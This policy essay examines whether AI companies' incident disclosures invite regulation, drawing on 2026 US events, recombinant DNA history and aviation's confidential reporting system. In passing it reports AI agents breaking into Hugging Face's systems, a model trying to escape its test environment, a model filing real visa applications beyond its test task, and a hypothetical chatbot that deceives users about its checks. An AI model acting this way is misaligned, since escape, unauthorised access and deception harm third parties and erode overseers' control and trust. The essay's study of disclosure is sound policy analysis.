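- On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners only, because the government had asked it to. Altman called this "bad news".
- On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.
- In early August the administration reportedly finished its rules for the voluntary system but declined to publish them.

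Two months later the rules were still secret. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders could not tell which models the rules covered or whether a company could still share its models with foreign governments.

Conner's case depends on an inference about why OpenAI agreed to the government's request. Nobody has shown that officials threatened the company, but Conner thinks they didn't need to, since OpenAI had just seen them force a competitor's models offline. That is plausible, but no company has tested it by refusing. Conner also accepts that the controls on Mythos might have been legitimate, and objects mainly to a president holding such power without disclosure rules or court review.

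In 2026 the government acted quickly and reversed itself within three weeks, but companies could not read the rules. Opponents of early rules usually fear a different problem, a badly written law that is hard to repeal. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticised the executive order for relying on broad discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that by the end of June some people in the industry were longing for the kind of regulation that Trump's predecessor had favoured.

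Discretion of this kind could discourage disclosure more than a strict law would. If a published rule requires a company to report any break-in but lets it keep selling the model once it has fixed the cause, a manager can predict fairly well what will follow a report. Under secret rules, the same report might lead to nothing or to a shutdown, and the outcome may depend on how officials feel about the company at the time. A cautious manager would plan for the shutdown. Someone who dislikes regulation might therefore prefer a short, clear law to no law at all.

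### Findings that organisations held back or toned down

In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review for papers, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis. One manager told researchers writing about recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had raised concerns that such systems could spread disinformation and unfair results, but the published version said they could promote accurate information and fairness.

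An internal Google page explained that even harmless-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Regulation was thus one of the company's stated concerns, along with reputation, but Reuters could not show which mattered in any particular case. Google declined to comment for the story. Its head of AI research, Jeff Dean, had defended blocking Timnit Gebru's paper that month, saying it dwelt on harms without discussing efforts to reduce them. The Google case is among the best evidence that a company has toned down research partly with regulators in mind, though at least at first the pressure came from managers, not from researchers censoring themselves.

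WIRED reported in December 2025, citing four anonymous people close to the situation, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish economic research that reflected badly on AI, such as work on job losses. Tom Cunningham, an economist who had left OpenAI that September, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that it had expanded the team's work, which covered disruption as well as benefits. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that as the leading builder of AI it should also offer solutions. Neither Kwon nor the company gave regulation as a reason. Concern about reputation could explain the reported reluctance at least as well, since customers and workers also read unemployment forecasts.

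In 2025 the British and US governments dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. In February the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that censorship and regulations had been used "under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators. A year later the Commerce Department removed two models from the market on national security grounds.

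Lutnick's statement is unusual because it openly links the move away from the word "safety" to a dislike of regulation. A government employee who heard it would have had good reason to expect colleagues to take a safety concern as a political statement. But renaming an institute does not necessarily mean suppressing its findings. The British institute continued to test models, and OpenAI cited its results on GPT-5.6 Sol when it disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

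### Disclosures that continued

Companies also kept publishing unflattering results when no accident had forced them to. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 with a system card, a document that describes a model's tests and faults. In it, the company reported that the model had tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs of one experiment. As Mills notes, Anthropic stressed that the task in those runs was impossible without escaping. Sceptical readers and legislators can still use the figure.

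Outside evaluators also saw some of the evidence. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face breach and published a report on the same day as OpenAI's. Anthropic was discussing a review that would give METR access to every transcript of its incidents. It promised to publish only one transcript, lightly redacted, and said that releasing the others at that stage would expose the affected organisations. Outside review is most useful in cases like this, where a company has a plausible reason for secrecy that nobody else can check.

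Some researchers were not reassured, including Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, who told reporters that "we can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models" (Gioino, *'We can't trust them completely'*, 2026). Chan's complaint was partly about accuracy. Companies had run models internally without the safeguards they used in public, so their published tests may not have reflected actual use. Chan also called the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable", which means that a company could publish everything it knew and still miss a good deal.

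In September OpenAI set itself deadlines for future reports. It will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, but complicated cases involving other organisations will take longer. Any employee can flag an incident, and those who are overruled can appeal to senior leaders. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, hoped the disclosures would help "inform shared standards and regulations".

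### Reports that California requires

The law now requires some disclosures that once depended on people's willingness to speak up. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the models trained with the most computing power to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for companies of this size.

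The definition of an incident is narrow and mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes. One broader category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue about whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies, because it happened during a test of hacking ability, but the test was not meant to make agents escape. The engineer's chatbot clearly falls outside the definition because it deceives users about routine checks.

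Where a duty to report applies, it removes much of the engineer's first worry, because filing a required report reveals almost nothing about whether its author likes regulation. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised summaries, which also protects the company's reputation. The second worry remains, because the reports go to the officials an opponent of regulation least wants to inform, and the summaries will go to the legislature.

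Voluntary disclosure can lead to demands for mandatory disclosure. At a panel on the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports were insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by powers to investigate. An opponent of regulation could fairly complain that companies had volunteered bad news, which campaigners then used to argue for a law. Arnold could answer that the reports had left out too much, as the German website affair suggests.

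### What the order of events can show about cause

Government action followed the disclosures of July and September, so the engineer's fear has some basis, but the order of events can't show how much of it the disclosures caused. Hugging Face would have announced its break-in whatever OpenAI did, and Mills reported that the breach led heads of AI companies to ask for stronger rules themselves. Officials who already distrusted Anthropic may also have been looking for a reason to act.

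The evidence that government action reduced later disclosure is weaker still. In July, Anthropic had more reason than any other company to fear the government, yet it voluntarily disclosed three break-ins four weeks after getting its models back. OpenAI disclosed its six incidents publicly while lawmakers were calling for stricter oversight. In December, after the subpoenas, the government's warning about encryption showed that AI companies were still bringing it sensitive discoveries. The German affair is the main evidence for such an effect, but OpenAI has not explained the delay.

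Counting disclosures can mislead because the number of failures was probably rising too. Suppose companies knew of 50 serious incidents in the first half of a year and published 5, then knew of 400 in the second half and published 16. The public would see more than three times as many reports, but the share published would fall from 10% to 4%. Tens of thousands of episodes were still under investigation in September, so nobody outside the companies could calculate the real share for 2026.

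A researcher could learn more from the time between discovery and publication. Anthropic published its three break-ins six days after discovering them, while OpenAI took up to 11 months to publish the oldest of its six incidents. If delays grew after the October subpoenas and were longest for the incidents most likely to interest the FTC, that would be fair evidence of a chilling effect, but seven weeks of data are not enough to tell. This method would also miss incidents that companies never published, and counting those would require an outside evaluator with access to the full records.

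## Biology and aviation: two fields that faced the same fear

A few months of AI disclosures are not enough to show what openness leads to, but biology and aviation have about fifty years of experience with it. In the 1970s, molecular biologists warned the public about their own experiments, then spent years fighting the laws that politicians proposed in response. In the same decade, American aviation adopted a system that lets pilots report their own mistakes without losing their licences.

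### The biologists' warning

The biologists worried about recombinant DNA, the joining of genetic material from different organisms. The first warning came privately in 1971, when Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair, describes how the cancer researcher Robert Pollack heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and told Berg that the bacteria might spread the virus's DNA among people. Berg was indignant but dropped the experiment, and no politician heard about the warning.

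Private warnings became less practical in 1973, when Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to join DNA. Scientists kept phoning Berg for materials to do what he called "some kind of horror experiment", and he found they often hadn't thought about the risks.

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published the Berg letter, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone experiments that might produce toxic, cancer-causing or antibiotic-resistant organisms until a conference could discuss them. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Philip Abelson, the editor of *Science*, feared that the debate would lead to "harmful restrictions on all scientific research", a fear that an AI engineer worried about regulation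 could express today.

In February 1975, more than 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and argued for days about risks that nobody could measure. Watson wanted to end the pause with or without guidelines. He and Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, were the only two who warned that regulating such risks could bring police into the laboratory, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015). On the last evening, lawyers told the scientists that they could be personally liable for an accident, which Berg said "put the fear of God into the audience".

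The organisers worked through much of that night and proposed four levels of containment, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. They also asked for regular reviews, so the precautions could loosen or tighten as evidence came in. Nearly everyone agreed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, adopted interim rules the next day and issued official guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines bound laboratories that took federal money, but private companies could ignore them.

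### Cambridge and Congress

On the day the NIH guidelines appeared, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a hearing on a containment laboratory that Harvard wanted to build. Mayor Al Vellucci had suggested that Harvard's scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer. The board heard more than 100 hours of testimony. On its advice, Cambridge became the first American city to pass a law on recombinant DNA, which essentially made the NIH guidelines binding there. The process had alarmed the scientists, but scientists had largely designed the rules that the city adopted.

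The proposals in Congress were harsher. Representative Richard Ottinger wanted fines of up to $50,000 and prison for anyone who broke the guidelines. Senator Edward Kennedy proposed an 11-member commission, mostly nonscientists, to license laboratories. Members of Congress had introduced 16 bills by 1978, and none became law. Scientists lobbied hard against them, the feared accidents did not happen, and Kennedy withdrew support for his bill. In February 1978 Berg wrote a new draft letter, in which he said that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm. He never published it because the bills were already losing momentum.

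The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of restriction. This is a counterexample to the claim that early rules are hard to remove, though a milder version of the guidelines still applies to institutions that take NIH money. The organisers of Asilomar had asked for regular reviews from the start, and the NIH could change its guidelines without a vote in Congress. A licensing law like Kennedy's might have lasted much longer.

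During the dispute, a California legislator implied that Berg supported a state bill that would make permanent a set of rules at least as strict as the NIH's. Berg replied that he was "unalterably opposed" to its intent. The legislator had assumed that because Berg had issued a warning, he wanted the law, which is the inference the engineer with the deceptive chatbot fears. Berg was famous enough to correct the record, but doing so took a lot of time. He had to travel to city councils and testify to Congress when he wanted to be in his laboratory.

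### Regret, and what would justify it

Watson came to think he had been a "jackass" to sign the letter. He called the pause "a silly emotional response" and, in 1977, a tactical mistake. When the journalist Jim Lehrer asked Berg in March of that year whether he regretted speaking out, Berg said it had been right at the time, but he didn't know what he would answer if he had to do it over again.

Berg was more confident by 2004, when he argued in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that the public trusted the scientists because they had raised the problem themselves "rather than having it raised against them". He concluded that this openness had helped them avoid restrictive national legislation. David Baltimore, who also signed the letter, said that "things would have been a lot worse" if they had kept quiet.

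Watson was right about the hazard. Berg himself wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented danger to public health. But nobody could have known that in 1974, so it doesn't show that the warning was a bad decision. The safety record also doesn't show how the warning affected the law. Watson can point to the 16 bills that followed the warning, but they all failed, which supports Berg. Berg and Baltimore also had an obvious reason to judge their own work favorably.

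Deciding between them requires estimating what would have happened if the scientists had said nothing. Suppose that a national law had a 30% chance of passing if scientists raised the alarm, a 60% chance if an outsider exposed the experiments, and no chance if neither happened. Silence would then have been the better way to avoid a law only if the chance of exposure was below 50%. It was probably higher, because participants in a scientific conference had already published their reservations in Science in 1973, and students such as Mertz were uneasy about the work.

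The two chances of a law passing are harder to estimate. The private papers of Kennedy, Ottinger and their colleagues might show whether the scientists' candour made these politicians more eager to legislate or more willing to leave matters to the NIH. Historians could also compare technologies whose dangers outsiders raised first. Berg noted that some countries ban genetically modified plants from their food supply but accept drugs made with the same techniques. That comparison is weak evidence, however, because patients have a much stronger reason to accept a new drug than shoppers have to accept a new food.

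### How aviation separates reports from punishment

On 1 December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too soon. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

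The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up a voluntary reporting programme. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* explains that the FAA realised pilots would be reluctant to confide in an agency that could punish them, so it asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA does aviation research but has no power over pilots. It has run the programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), since April 1976.

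In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina gives an example of a typical report. Another radio call drowned out the part of an instruction that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", and Accascina flew through the corner of restricted airspace. Nothing bad happened, but the same confusion could cause a collision on a busier day.

When a report like this arrives, two NASA analysts read it within five working days, and one may phone the pilot for more detail. NASA date-stamps the strip of the form that carries the pilot's name and contact details, returns it as proof of filing and keeps no copy. It also removes anything else that could identify the people involved and, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, destroys the original reports.

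The proof of filing matters if the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, for example from radar. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the agency may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
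- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The promise of confidentiality also doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA receives both kinds of report, with names attached.

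NASA received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026, and the total has passed 2.3 million. In 2023, after ASRS passed on a warning, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge, so that pilots would not mistake the marked pavement for part of a taxi route. Reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans nonessential cockpit activity during critical stages of a flight.

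That rule is regulation, so ASRS doesn't remove the worry that a report will help to bring about a new law. It changes s, the personal harm to the speaker in the earlier comparison. Immunity makes s negative for a pilot who has broken a rule, because filing a report takes little effort and insures against a penalty, so even a pilot who dislikes the FAA's rules has a good reason to file.

The same incentive makes the reports less reliable as data, because a pilot may describe a mistake in a way that minimises the blame. NASA does not verify the reports. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's measurements. Many events also go unreported, because people haven't heard of ASRS or don't think the event was serious. The agency therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends.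 The rise from 400 to 10,000 reports a month does not mean that the danger of flying has risen by the same factor. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database.

### Where AI differs

The table compares both fields with AI.

| | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Aviation | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement about the hazard | Low | High | High for break-ins, low for extinction |
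| Commercial stakes | Small at first | Large | Very large |
| Visibility of accidents | Uncertain | High for crashes, low for near misses | Often low |
| Trusted recipient | The NIH, which also funded the research | NASA | None that is well established |

AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction much as biologists disagreed about new plagues. A reporting system can't settle that kind of argument, because nobody can report an event that hasn't happened. The engineer with the deceptive chatbot is more like the pilot. Colleagues may disagree about how much the invented checks matter, but they can see in the logs that the chatbot invented them.

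Commercial interests make AI quite different from early recombinant DNA research. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, an early biotechnology company, until 1976. Berg thought the biologists were credible because they had every reason to want to be left alone. He doubted that a conference like Asilomar would work as well for later disputes, partly because economic self-interest affected so many of them. When an AI company warns of danger, some people suspect it of advertising its product or trying to hold back its rivals. Airlines also have a lot of money at stake, but they gain little from each other's crashes, which can frighten passengers away from flying.

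Accidents are also easier to hide in AI. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers can see a wayward aircraft on radar without any report, whereas people outside an AI company often have to wait for it to volunteer the evidence. Pilots report incidents partly because somebody may already know about them. An AI company may also be unaware of its own incidents. Anthropic found its break-ins only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

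### Proposals for confidential AI reports

Several groups have proposed an AI version of ASRS. In its memo *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), the American advocacy group ARI called for a voluntary hub modelled on federally run reporting systems. Contributors could give their names to the hub's staff and remain anonymous to everyone else. ARI argued that existing databases, which can't offer a legal guarantee of confidentiality, mostly collect incidents already reported in the news.

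*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage reporting. It called adverse event reporting a critical first step towards using data to weigh the costs and benefits of regulation. Opponents of regulation might welcome such data, because it can also show that a rule is unnecessary, as the record of safe experiments did for recombinant DNA. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggested that confidentiality would reassure companies that fear for their reputations, but warned that attackers could abuse a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents.

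The most detailed plan came from industry. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations including Nvidia and Cisco, published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would have to report any AI system that broke into somebody else's computers, leaked confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. The draft calls for a confidential report within four business days, a public account within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

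SAFE's main weakness is that members have no formal legal protection when they disclose damaging details. The FAA can promise pilots leniency because it would otherwise be the one punishing them. An industry alliance can't make that promise on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general. Nvidia's Julien Soriano said there had been very little pushback and that companies wanted to share, but members may become less eager after a plaintiff first quotes a report in a lawsuit. Flores thought lawmakers would find it hard to offer immunity to AI companies after a summer of escapes and break-ins.

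Accascina objected that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA. SAFE's members would run it, and governments could only be "non-controlling observers". He also worried that SAFE might share its lessons only with members, leaving outside developers to repeat mistakes that members already understood. He proposed keeping reports confidential by default and making the lessons public, as aviation does.

The aviation comparison also supports less secrecy than SAFE's backers may suppose. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes ASRS as a system for learning from flight accidents, but ASRS's confidentiality does not cover accidents. The breach at Hugging Face harmed another company, so it was arguably closer to an accident than to a near miss. Under the aviation model, an independent investigator would receive the report with the names attached. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly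 argues that unless operators, regulators and investigators are separate, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them.

The US government began designing its own process in October 2026, after an incident that would have suited ASRS. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form during testing. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force responded by demanding immediate disclosure, whereas a pilot who promptly reported an inadvertent, harmless mistake could expect leniency.

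The force then put Emil Michael, a senior official in the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. Companies may trust a military department with secrets, but the department buys AI and was in a legal fight with Anthropic that year, so it is not a neutral recipient as NASA is. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software company's website, says that the force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. The evidence is thin, but if the claim is true, this would supply the protection that SAFE lacks. Aviation has a recent precedent for protecting organisations as well as individuals. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) describes an FAA order that protects certain safety information when industry groups share it voluntarily.

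A law can require people to report incidents and still protect them when they do. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) points to a European aviation law that combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment and removes names from reports, and it suggests a similar approach for the European Union's AI Act. The sceptics in *Calls Grow For A Federal AI Incident Database* warn that broad reporting mandates could raise compliance costs and litigation risk. Narrow mandates, however, can miss serious incidents. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Californian officials said that even the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for a compulsory report.

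None of this would help the engineer much yet. A chatbot that invents its checks doesn't fit SAFE's main categories, because it hasn't broken into anything or leaked a secret. SAFE also expects reports from organisations, whereas anyone who notices a hazard in aviation can write to NASA without asking an employer. ARI's hub comes closer to that than the other AI proposals, because its staff could know who the engineer was without telling the company or Congress.
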